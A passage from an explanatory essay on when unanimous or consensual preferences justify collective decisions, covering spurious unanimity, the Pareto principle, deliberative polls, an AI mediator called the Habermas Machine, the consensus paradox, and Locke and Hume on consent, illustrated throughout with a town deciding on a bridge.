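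Mongin then makes three claims about an observer, such as a policy-maker, who ranks options on society's behalf:

1. The observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The bare fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer's reasons must come only from the individuals' preferences and their reasons for holding them.

He supports the second claim by pointing out that someone's taste for reading isn't a sufficient argument for spending more on libraries, even if everybody shares that taste. The third claim expresses the idea behind the Pareto principle, that an observer should respect people's judgments instead of adding her own.

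So the observer can adopt people's conclusion when they share reasons. When their reasons conflict, she would need a way to decide between them, which the third claim rules out. Their agreement then gives her no reason either to do what they all want or to refuse. Mongin calls it spurious unanimity when people prefer the same option for different reasons.

His example is a bridge that would connect a poor, traditional country with a fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation would pay for it. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they expect it to bring in many foreign goods and techniques, which will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but if they agreed on what it would do, at least one group would lose its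 reason for wanting it.

Differing reasons are not always a problem. In the town, the commuter wants the bridge to save time and another resident wants it because of the clinic. The bridge can serve both purposes, so an observer can accept both reasons. Mongin's argument is persuasive when accepting one group's reasons means rejecting the other's.

Mongin thinks this can happen even when everyone knows exactly what the bridge will do. Suppose it will certainly end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" welcome the first effect and regret the second, because they expect the poor to demand more political power once they are better off. The "sentimentalists" feel the opposite way about both. If each group gives its welcome effect a value of 5 and its unwelcome effect a value of −2, the total is 3 for each group, so both support the bridge.

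This version is less convincing. An observer who averaged the two groups' values would get 1.5 for each effect and 3 in total, so she would still favour the bridge. Mongin can reply that averaging is a way of deciding between conflicting reasons, which the third claim rules out. But a defender of the Pareto principle could equally take this as a sign that the third claim is too strict.

### A duel that both men want

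Averaging gives a very different result when people also disagree about the facts. In an example from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), two gentlemen agree to fight a duel in which the loser will die. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5.

Suppose each is 90 per cent sure that he will win. Each then expects

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4,

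which is better than the 0 he gets from no duel. Both men want to fight, so by the Pareto principle society should rank the duel above no duel.

Let *p* be the probability that the first man wins. He wants to fight only if *p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* must be above 5/6. The second man wins with probability 1 − *p*, so he wants to fight only if *p* is below 1/6. No probability is both above 5/6 and below 1/6, so no shared belief about who will win would make both men want the duel.

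An observer who can compare the two men's values doesn't need to know who is the better shot, because whoever wins, one man gains 1 and the other loses 5, for a total of −4.

A town could agree on a plan because each side expects to win, as two people might agree to a duel. Suppose a bridge will bring customers to one of two shopping streets and ruin the other, and half the residents own shops on one street and half on the other. If each group is 90 per cent sure that its own street will get the customers, everyone may vote for the bridge, even though they can all see that one street will lose far more than the other gains.

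### Letting people take risks they accept

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, defends financial agreements that people make for conflicting reasons. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl had proposed restricting trades that are really bets, because such trades add risk without creating anything. Duffie imagines two investors who bet against each other, each knowing that the other simply disagrees, when nobody else can get hurt. He sees no good philosophical reason to stop them.

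Duffie also asks why a difference in beliefs should count for less than a difference in tastes, when we can't always tell the two apart from people's choices. Someone who pays a lot for a contract that pays out if it rains may think rain is likely, or may need money more when it rains.

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, both gain when Alice trades her banana for Bob's apple. Ann thinks there is a two-in-three chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one in three, so both expect to gain from a bet. The two exchanges have the same mathematical form, but Ann and Bill can't both be right. An observer may not be able to tell beliefs from tastes by watching people choose, but she can ask them.

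Duffie's defence and the duel argument are more compatible than they look. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say only that society can't use the two men's agreement to justify the duel, not that anyone should prevent it. If all the shopkeepers knowingly accept the risk, that may be a reason to let them build the bridge at their own expense, but it isn't evidence that the bridge would make the town better off.

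### Limiting the principle to shared beliefs

Most critics of the Pareto principle want to restrict it rather than abandon it. Economists had already proved that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a society that follows the unrestricted principle may have to adopt one person's beliefs or tastes to keep its own preferences consistent. Gilboa and colleagues avoid this by applying the principle only where everyone assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes at stake. They prove that society's values must then be a weighted sum of individuals' values, and its probabilities a weighted sum of individuals' probabilities.

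That restriction excludes some sensible agreements. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Agnes wants $1 million for a start-up that she thinks has a 90 per cent chance of making $10 million. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 per cent, but he will put up the money for half the profit because he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. They disagree about the odds, but both would want the deal at either figure. Gilboa and colleagues therefore propose accepting an agreement if there is at least one belief under which everybody would want it, a test that allows the start-up deal but rules out the duel.

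But the shared belief need not be one that anybody holds, so a far-fetched possibility in which the duel brings both men eternal bliss would be enough for the duel to pass the test. The economists acknowledge this weakness and say that users must take care over which possibilities they include. Somebody therefore has to decide which possibilities are serious before the test is useful.

Regulators who try to apply such tests face another difficulty. *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (Crès and Tvede, 2018) gives an example in which Ann trades with Cai, who shares her beliefs and wants insurance, and Bill trades with Djal, who shares his beliefs and also wants insurance. A regulator has no reason to object to either trade, but everyone ends up with the same holdings as if Ann had bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. If the regulator looks only at holdings,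 and doesn't withdraw its approval when Cai and Djal drop out, it has to approve the bet between Ann and Bill. Crès and Tvede prove that allowing every trade is the only policy that meets three consistency conditions of this kind, so anyone who wants to restrict bets has to reject one of them.

Even agreement on beliefs isn't always enough. In one of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, look at it privately and put it back. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other person did too, and so a 10 per cent chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. If both people report 10 per cent, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the number is two and certainly even. The two people agree on the probability and reason in the same way, but both are badly wrong because neither knows what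 the other saw.

*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the 2004 restriction can commit society to a preference that everyone would drop if they pooled their private information. For example, two residents might both say that a bridge is safe because each knows of only one of two design flaws, which are harmless separately but fatal together.

Kurata and Nakamura (December 2025) found in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that spurious unanimity can arise even among people who share all their beliefs, if those beliefs are imprecise. In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think that the probability of some event is between 20 and 80 per cent. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and would give Bob −70 if it happens and 30 if it doesn't. Keeping things as they are gives both of them 0.

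At a probability of 80 per cent, Ann would expect 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she won't say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob won't say so either, because he would expect the same gain at 20 per cent. They reach the same conclusion by relying on opposite ends of their shared range of probabilities. But the reform would leave them with an average of −20 whatever happens, which gives society a reason to say that the status quo is at least as good, even though neither of them will.

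Kurata and Nakamura prove that, if people's tastes are diverse enough, a society that always respects agreement reached for conflicting reasons must ignore somebody's tastes unless everyone assigns the same exact probability to each event. They suggest respecting such agreement only where people's tastes agree about the outcomes at stake. The result is relevant to meetings where nobody will defend the status quo. The people there may be unsure in ways that favour opposite interests, so their reluctance to defend it doesn't show that they share a reason for change.

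### Agreement among people deciding for others

Nehring (2005) argues in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* that unanimous preferences deserve more respect when the people who hold them are deciding for themselves. He imagines three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires that the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm.

| Judge | Duty | Negligence | Cause | Damages |
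| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

All three judges would refuse damages. But each requirement has the support of two of the three judges, so a court that decided each point by majority and then applied the law would award damages.

Requiring more than two-thirds of the judges to accept each point would prevent this conflict. Nehring proves that no such fix exists for many decisions that are more complicated. For example, if a town will build a bridge when it meets at least two of four criteria, any method that decides each criterion separately can overturn a unanimous verdict, unless one person decides everything.

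Nehring thinks the Pareto principle is compelling when people share an interest in the outcome, but weak when they share responsibility for a decision about somebody else. The judges owe the parties a decision that follows from the law, and agreeing doesn't fulfil that duty. It's less clear that the majority's reasoning should prevail. If each judge is right about each point 70 per cent of the time, and each point was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the chance that all three points are true is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. At 90 per cent reliability, it is about 73 per cent. So the judges' unanimous verdict may well be correct, though their agreement doesn't make it correct.

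On Nehring's view, residents' agreement would count most when they will use the bridge and pay for it themselves. It would count less when they are deciding whether people on the far bank should have a clinic within reach, or a road through their settlement.

### Agreeing on a sentence

Unlike the two men in the duel, who want the same thing, people can endorse the same sentence while wanting different things. All 100 residents of a town might sign a statement that it needs a better way across the river, when 40 of them mean a bridge, 35 mean a ferry and 25 mean a bus that uses the old bridge ten miles upstream. None of the three policies has majority support.

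Truthfulness was the most popular request in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's data, with 49 per cent of people asking for it. Most of them just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Among those who explained what they meant, some wanted claims backed by reliable sources or expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides so that they could make up their own minds, and others wanted unpopular facts without "political correctness". If most experts agree and a vocal minority rejects their view, a chatbot can't easily satisfy all three groups. One participant asked a chatbot about the safety of COVID vaccines and considered its replies propaganda, although they were factually correct.

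Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also describe an earlier study in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan broadly agreed that AI should be accessible. In discussions of education, the Nigerian participants took accessibility to mean good-quality output, while the German and Japanese participants took it to mean adapting to the individual student.

Vague agreement can still rule something out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found errors in chatbots' answers that included made-up book titles credited to real authors, which fail by any of the standards of truth that people described. Likewise, the council can safely conclude from the signed statement that it shouldn't close the old bridge. To find out whether the town agrees on anything more, the council would have to ask about a specific crossing, site and tax.

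## Whether discussion brings out what people want

The council could bring residents together to talk about the bridge before asking them again. Someone who had ticked yes without much thought would learn that the tax is $400, hear from people whose houses stand where the approach road would go, and have to explain her answer to neighbours who disagreed. Supporters of deliberative democracy, a school of thought that puts reasoned discussion at the centre of politics, claim that people give more considered answers after this kind of discussion.

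Discussion could address several problems with stated preferences. People with no opinion could form one, people with false beliefs could correct them, and someone could suggest an option that had been left out. But a person who reconsiders may create a new preference instead of finding an old one, and in a group she also has to think about how others will react.

### How a deliberative poll works

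The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe one called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. It had six steps:

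1. A research organisation drew a random sample of voters from its national panel, in proportions meant to match the electorate.
2. Before seeing any material, the voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
3. They received a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked it, as had an advisory committee.
4. The organisers assigned them at random to groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained not to hint at her own views.
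5. Each group discussed the proposals and agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
6. At the end of the weekend, everyone filled in the same questionnaire again, in confidence.

The groups never voted, even by a show of hands. A participant could argue for a proposal on Saturday and rate it 2 on Sunday without anyone in her group finding out, which removes much of the reason to falsify a preference. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

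A control group of 844 other people from the same panel answered the questionnaires at about the same times but had no briefing or discussions.

### What changed in Dallas, and for how long

Twenty-six of the proposals divided the parties sharply. On each of these, most Republicans and most Democrats with an opinion were on opposite sides, and at least 15 per cent of each party had chosen opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the parties had moved closer together on 20 of the 26, or on to the same side, by comparison with the control group, whose answers hardly changed. Some of the shifts were very large:

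| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | Republicans | 69% | 48% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |

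The parties didn't always converge. The difference between their average ratings of a Green New Deal grew from 4.6 to 5.0 points, mostly because Republicans liked it even less after discussing it. They moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that hadn't divided them sharply.

Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the middle of the scale on all 26 divisive proposals. They also moved significantly more than people in the control group who started at the ends of the scale. This comparison is needed because people at the end of a scale can only move inward, so anyone who answers a little differently the second time will seem to have moderated.

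It is less clear which part of the weekend changed people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues say that in earlier polls, people who only received information changed their views little or not at all. An experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, had more mixed results. Half the participants discussed airport expansion first and revenue-sharing between towns second, and the other half did the reverse, so researchers could compare people who had discussed a subject with people who hadn't yet. Luskin and Paluck report that the discussions accounted for much of the change on one issue but not on the other. People may have changed their minds on the other issue because they had read the briefing or had started paying attention once they knew they would attend.

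Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again ten months later to see whether the Dallas changes had lasted (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into one score, from most liberal to most conservative. Participants had moved much of the way back to where they started, and there was no clear lasting effect on their policy views compared with the control group. According to the educational website PolicyEd, their feelings towards the other party had mostly reverted too.

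In October 2020, participants in the weekend of discussion favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while the control group favoured him by 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening" among people who had paid little attention to politics. Participants followed the campaign more closely, were more likely to think their opinions worth hearing, and more often knew which party controlled each house of Congress. But in their analysis, the changes of opinion over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, so most of the gap is still unexplained.

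Fishkin and colleagues don't think the return to earlier policy views undermines the poll. It is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual company and news. A jury's verdict likewise stands even if the jurors have forgotten the evidence a year later.

A juror, though, isn't reporting what she wants. If a resident favours the bridge in May, opposes it in September after a weekend of discussion, and favours it again the following July, it's hard to say that the council should act on her September answer. That answer was a reflective preference, but by July she no longer held it. She may have forgotten the arguments, or heard better ones since. The council could find out which by reminding her of what she heard in September and asking her again.

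### Easier to combine, without agreeing

Discussion could help the council even if residents went on disagreeing. Ruth, Omar and Ines, the councillors whose votes went in a circle, had three different first choices, but that alone didn't cause the circle. The options can be arranged on a line from bridge to ferry to no crossing. Ruth likes the bridge best and no crossing least, which fits the line. Omar's favourite is the ferry in the middle, so his ranking fits too. Ines's ranking doesn't fit, because she likes no crossing best but prefers the bridge at the far end to the ferry in the middle, since a bridge would last.

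Suppose that after a discussion of running costs, Ines comes to care mainly about how much the town spends, and moves the ferry up to second place. All three rankings now fit the line, which theorists call being single-peaked. The ferry beats both the bridge and having no crossing, each by two votes to one. The circle is gone, although each councillor's first choice is unchanged.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) used rankings that people gave before and after deliberative polls to test whether real discussion brings rankings closer to being single-peaked. They consider unanimity unrealistic, but found that discussion did have this effect. The effect was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. They also report that it wasn't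 merely a by-product of people coming to agree on what to do.

This is probably the best evidence that discussion helps turn many preferences into something a group can act on. But it doesn't show that people came up with their way of arranging the options themselves. A briefing that lists the options from cheapest to most expensive encourages everyone to think about cost, while one that lists them by damage to the riverbank might lead to equally orderly rankings with a different winner. The briefing's influence could also explain why the effect was larger on unfamiliar issues, where people had fewer ideas of their own about how to arrange the options.

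### An AI mediator

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published a system that, unlike deliberative polls, tries to produce agreement. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who made reasoned agreement central to democratic theory.

The system uses two language models. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts a set of possible group statements, for instance 32. The other predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system then counts the predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election and returns the winning draft, or the top few.

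In the experiments, people ranked the drafts they received, wrote criticisms of the winner, ranked a set of revised drafts, and chose between the original winner and the revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes, and members of a group never spoke to one another.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with 5,734 participants. People tended to prefer the AI system's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, they preferred the AI's statements in 56 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. This figure measures how often people preferred the AI's wording to a person's, not how many people agreed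 with a statement.

According to the same summary, the system presented the majority's position better than human mediators did, but the two did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. Groups became less divided after using the system, but groups that talked without a mediator did not. The researchers found similar results in an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

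*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team, assesses what the system would need before anyone used it for real decisions. The system gave minority opinions weight in proportion to their numbers in the first round, but too much weight after people had written their criticisms. Its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, in which case it would in effect miscount their votes. It also depends on people writing what they think, and a resident who learned how it worked could exaggerate her opposition to pull the statement her way.

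The groups had at most five members. For a town, Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. Residents could check their own table's statement, which they couldn't easily do with a single text drawn from 1,000 opinions. Nobody had yet shown that this works, or that people would take part in good faith when the political stakes were real.

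### Endorsing a statement written to win endorsement

When five people all endorse a statement, how strongly this suggests that they agree depends on how many other statements the mediator considered first.

Imagine that each of five people has an even chance of accepting any given draft, depending on details of the wording, and that their reactions are independent. The chance that all five accept a particular draft is 1 in 32. But a mediator who writes 32 drafts, and can predict everyone's reactions perfectly, will find at least one that all five accept with probability

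1 − (31/32)³² ≈ 0.64.

The group would then unanimously endorse a statement nearly two times in three, although at least one member would have rejected almost any other draft. Real reactions aren't independent coin tosses, and the real system predicts them imperfectly, but the general point still holds, and the study offers some support for it. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election was mainly responsible for the high endorsement.

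Human mediators also look for wording that everyone will accept, and this can be useful. Two neighbours who sign a carefully worded agreement about a fence have still agreed about the fence. The problem is with statements that commit nobody to anything. Supporters of a bridge, a ferry and a bus could all sign the statement about a better way across the river, so a system that selects only for endorsement will choose it over one that names a particular crossing. Tessler and colleagues say that the statements were informative in small groups, but warn that optimising for endorsement in large ones might produce short, bland texts.

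They also define common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily holding them as deep personal beliefs. On that definition, a resident's endorsement of the group's statement shows that she is willing to continue the conversation on that basis, but not that the statement is what she wants.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that people who never meet aren't deliberating, and that participants come to understand each other's values through the friction the system avoids. The study didn't measure whether people came to respect or trust one another more, so in his view it can't rule out that the machine found "a linguistic compromise" and created an illusion of consensus. He also worries that people who regard a machine as neutral may examine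 its statements less critically.

Tessler and colleagues accept that keeping participants apart sacrifices some trust and empathy, but point out that it also frees them from worrying about what the others will think. In surveys afterwards, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which is an advantage over a public meeting. The wording of a statement could still change someone's mind without her feeling pressured, although the team found no statistical evidence that bias in the statements had affected how opinions changed.

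Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, draws on several recent critics to argue that endorsement alone is too weak a measure. He proposes that a mediator link each clause to the contributions behind it, and check the link by removing a contribution and regenerating the text. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresent them, and every statement would include a line listing the conflicts it leaves unresolved. He has not yet tested this design.

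As a simpler check, the council could have the system draft the most acceptable statement it can in favour of the bridge and the most acceptable one against it, then show each to half of the residents. If nearly everyone endorses whichever statement they see, the endorsements reveal little about whether residents want the bridge. The council would learn something about what they want if one statement failed to win endorsement despite its skilful wording.

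### Why agreement may be the wrong aim

People will follow a group even when it is plainly wrong. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch had actors unanimously give false answers to questions with obvious answers, and many of the real participants gave the same false answers. A resident who would misreport an obvious fact to avoid standing alone is unlikely to defend their own view about a bridge more firmly.

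Discussion can also make a group more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarization and gives two causes. When most members lean one way, the group hears mostly arguments for that side. Members also compare themselves with one another and move towards what the group seems to admire. Suppose eight of ten residents lean towards the bridge and each resident gives two arguments for their own side. The group hears sixteen arguments for the bridge and four against, and may well end up unanimously in favour, though a different ten residents might have ended up unanimously against it.

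A deliberative poll counters this with balanced briefings, mixed groups and private answers, and the parties in Dallas mostly moved closer together. Random groups aren't enough when opinion is lopsided. If 90 residents in 100 favour the bridge, nearly a quarter of random groups of 13 will contain none of the other ten. In those groups, the case against the bridge will have to come from the briefing and the experts.

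Pressure and one-sided arguments distort a discussion while it is going on. *The consensus paradox*, by Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer, examines what happens after a discussion produces agreement. People trust an agreement reached through discussion because the discussion exposed it to objections. But the closer the group comes to unanimity, the less reason anyone has to look for new objections. Members also forget the arguments for their view because nobody makes them defend it, and anyone who develops doubts is reluctant to be the only dissenter. So once people agree, they stop testing their view against objections, even though that testing was the reason to trust the agreement.

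When people agree on a decision without questioning its premise, the damage can spread to later decisions. In one example, a parliament agrees to ban abortion because it considers the embryo a human being. Years later, it relies on that premise, which nobody has questioned since, to decide about research on embryos. Similarly, a town that unanimously approved a bridge based on a forecast of growing traffic might use the same forecast to justify a bypass.

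Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer offer a weak hypothesis, that people improve their arguments less after near-unanimity than after a divided decision, and a strong one, that their arguments get worse. Nobody had tested either when they wrote. A study of parliamentary debates seems to count against both hypotheses, since it found that politicians justified their positions better on less polarised issues. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer reply that the study covered debates before a decision, and that people can still disagree about an issue that isn't polarised.

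Marta Wojciechowska objects that a group should be judged by whether it reaches the correct answer, not by how many reasons its members can recite. In her view, as summarised by Friberg-Fernros, Karlsson Schaffer and Holst (2019) in *Deliberation after Consensus*, a group that fully agrees on both its choice and its reasons needn't make worse decisions in future than one that agrees only partly. This seems right as long as the answer stays correct. If traffic falls, however, a town that has forgotten why it wanted the bridge will be slow to notice that the reason no longer applies. Appointing a devil's advocate, one of the remedies for the paradox, would cost much less than an unneeded bridge.

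Whether disagreement is worth preserving also depends on the group's task. Landemore and Page (2015) argue in *Deliberation and disagreement* that unanimity is a good goal for solving problems but generally a bad one for making predictions. If someone finds a cheaper site for the bridge that also avoids the settlement, the others can recognise that it is better, and their agreement is a sign that the search has worked. For predictions, Landemore and Page recommend "positive dissensus", in which people end the discussion with different estimates that the group can then combine.

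Three residents might forecast 2,000, 3,000 and 7,000 crossings a day for a planned bridge. If the true number turns out to be 4,200, their average of 4,000 is off by only 200, because the errors partly cancel. If the third resident had given in and the group had settled on 3,000, the forecast would have been off by 1,200. A council that needs both a site and a forecast might therefore aim for agreement when choosing the site but avoid it when forecasting crossings. How much a resident values twenty minutes a day is not something the group can work out for her or estimate by averaging predictions, and there is no obvious reason why discussion should bring everyone to the same answer.

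### Agreeing on what matters

Some theorists still think that people who deliberate have to aim at unanimity and argue as if they could reach it, even if they don't expect to. A resident who gives reasons for the bridge is trying to persuade the others to accept them, and she would have little reason to offer any if she thought persuasion was impossible.

A more modest goal is what Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek call meta-consensus, which Friberg-Fernros and colleagues describe as agreement on how to conceptualise an issue but not necessarily on how to resolve it. Residents might all accept that the clinic, the houses beside the road and the $400 are relevant, and that nobody is foolish or selfish for caring about any of them, but still weigh them differently. Unlike in Mongin's spurious unanimity, where people want the same thing for conflicting reasons, these residents recognise the same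 reasons, so the council can learn fairly clearly from a vote how they weigh those reasons against each other.

This kind of agreement fits the evidence better. People in deliberative polls came closer to ranking options along a shared line, and an AI mediator could write that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Such agreement also leaves people something to argue about, which should make the consensus paradox less severe.

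Agreement on premises still has some of the dangers of full agreement. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young warned that people can agree on premises that hide an injustice. If everyone at the meeting accepts that the decision is about cost and travel time, a family that has lived beside the river for six generations may find its objection treated as irrelevant. The council can't detect this by checking how many people share the premises, because the family may have accepted them too, or stayed at home.

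### A sample and the rest of the town

Suppose a town of 10,000 holds a deliberative poll on a proposed bridge with 100 randomly chosen residents. Ninety favour the bridge on Friday, but only forty do on Sunday, after a weekend of discussion. The sample represented the town on Friday, but by Sunday it shows what the town might think if everyone had spent the weekend studying the proposal. The other 9,900 residents have not done so, and most of them still want the bridge.

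The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks this counts against giving such panels power. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), she argues that letting them make decisions would make the political system as a whole less democratically legitimate. She also notes that if the town votes on the panel's recommendation without knowing the panel's reasons, the decision will rest on raw opinion, which cancels the benefit of the discussions. But if the panel decides, 9,900 people have to accept a conclusion they don't share, on the grounds that they would have shared it if they had been there.

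Even that claim is a prediction about residents. A second random sample might confirm it if that group met separately, used a briefing written by different people, and shifted its opinions in the same direction. That would be good evidence of what residents would think after discussion, though they would not hold that view yet.

Fishkin concedes most of the public doesn't hold the views that people form in a deliberative poll. He treats the poll's result as a recommendation, and his larger answer is to extend the discussion to everyone. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday during a presidential campaign when the whole country would discuss the issues in small groups. He admits it would be elaborate and expensive, but thinks the only obstacle is a lack of political will. Fishkin and colleagues report that an online platform with an automated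 moderator has already handled up to 1,000 people in 104 groups.

A day of discussion for the whole town would meet Lafont's objection, because the considered views would then be the public's own. It would have to be held shortly before each decision if the public's views faded as quickly as those of the voters in Dallas. Until a town has held such a day, the council can tell residents what a hundred of their neighbours concluded and why, and then ask whether they agree.

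## Consensus as a basis for legitimacy

Suppose the council holds its day of discussion, and 90 of 100 residents still want the bridge. The council then bills everyone $400, including the ten who don't want the bridge. Whether it may do that is a question of legitimacy, the moral standing to impose a decision on people.

Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is good. If a council taxes a town to build a bridge and the traffic never comes, it has wasted the town's money, but it may have had every right to collect the tax. If a rich resident builds an excellent bridge without asking anybody and bills the neighbours $400 each, they don't owe the money, even if the bridge is worth more than that to each of them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing what is best doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule.

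If agreement is to settle whether the council may charge the ten, it has to give the council a right it didn't have before.

### Wanting, voting, consenting and accepting

A resident who supports the bridge may be doing any of four things, and she can do each without the others:

- Preferring the outcome: she ranks the bridge with its tax above having neither.
- Voting for it: she marks a ballot that helps to decide whether the town builds it.
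- Consenting to it: she permits the council to do something that it would otherwise have no right to do, such as take her $400.
- Accepting the procedure: she regards the result as binding on her whichever way it goes.

What people consent to, vote for or accept can differ from what they want. A woman who comes home to find that her neighbour has painted her fence may love the colour, but she never gave permission. She might let him park across her drive but wish he would park somewhere else. A resident who wants a ferry may vote for a bridge because the ferry has no chance of winning. Another may vote against the bridge, lose, and pay the tax for it without resentment because she thinks the vote was fair.

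The council's survey asked whether people want a bridge, so it records at most a preference. Nobody told residents that their answers would decide anything, asked for permission to charge them, or asked what they would accept if the decision went against them. The council most needs to know that last point about the ten. If all ten would accept losing a fair vote, that would help the council more than a few more yes answers.

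### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

The classic case for consent comes from Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argues that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can subject a person to political power without that person's consent. But he doesn't ask everyone to consent to every decision. Illness and business keep people away from meetings, and their interests conflict, so a society that needed unanimity would dissolve almost at once. People who form a community therefore agree, by joining it, to let the majority decide. On this view, the ten who opposed the bridge still owe the tax, because they had already agreed to belong to a town that decides by majority.

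Few residents remember agreeing to obey their government. Locke answers that people also consent tacitly. Anyone who owns land under a government, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highway has consented to obey its laws for as long as they do so. They can end the obligation by giving up the land and leaving. Only an express promise makes someone a permanent member of the society.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume argued that living in a country does not show consent to its government. He said that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not really free to leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and does not consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he would have to jump into the ocean to leave.

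Leaving a town is easier than leaving a ship, but the point still applies. If moving house would cost a resident $20,000, she will stay and pay a $400 annual tax whether or not she agrees to it. Her staying shows only that she would rather pay than move.

Hume also argues that a person can consent tacitly only if she believes the matter depends on her choice. Most people think they owe obedience to their government by birth, so it would be absurd to read their obedience as a choice. They may obey willingly because they think the ruler already has a right to rule, but then their willingness can't be what gives the ruler that right. Something similar could happen in the bridge survey if residents say yes because they assume the council has the authority to build whatever it likes.

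Hume adds a historical argument, that nearly all governments began in conquest or usurpation. Even in England's settlement of 1689, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million. This is weaker as a reply to Locke, who had already observed that what has happened is a poor guide to what ought to happen. But if, as Locke holds, only consent can make power legitimate, and hardly anyone has given it, then hardly any government is legitimate. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff more or less accepted this conclusion in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970). Hume instead held that consent is the best foundation a government can have, but that there must be others, since it is so rare.

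### The survey as a consent form

Hume thought the truest tacit consent came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. His examples suggest that consent is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, is not forced or deceived, has a real alternative, and understands that the choice is hers.

The survey does badly on all of these. A resident who thinks the tax is $40 hasn't agreed to pay $400. A resident whose employer will build the bridge may not have felt free to say no. The council didn't offer the ferry as an alternative. More importantly, a resident who says no will still have to pay if the others say yes, so she can't choose to keep her $400, which is the alternative that matters for consent. And if residents were granting permission, those who thought they were giving an opinion didn't know it.

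The council could fix most of this for the ninety by sending them a form. On it, the council would state the tax, promise that nobody will see who refused, and ask each person to agree to pay $400 if the town builds the bridge. Each signature would then be valid consent. But the ninety still could not consent for the other ten, because a person can give away only her own money.

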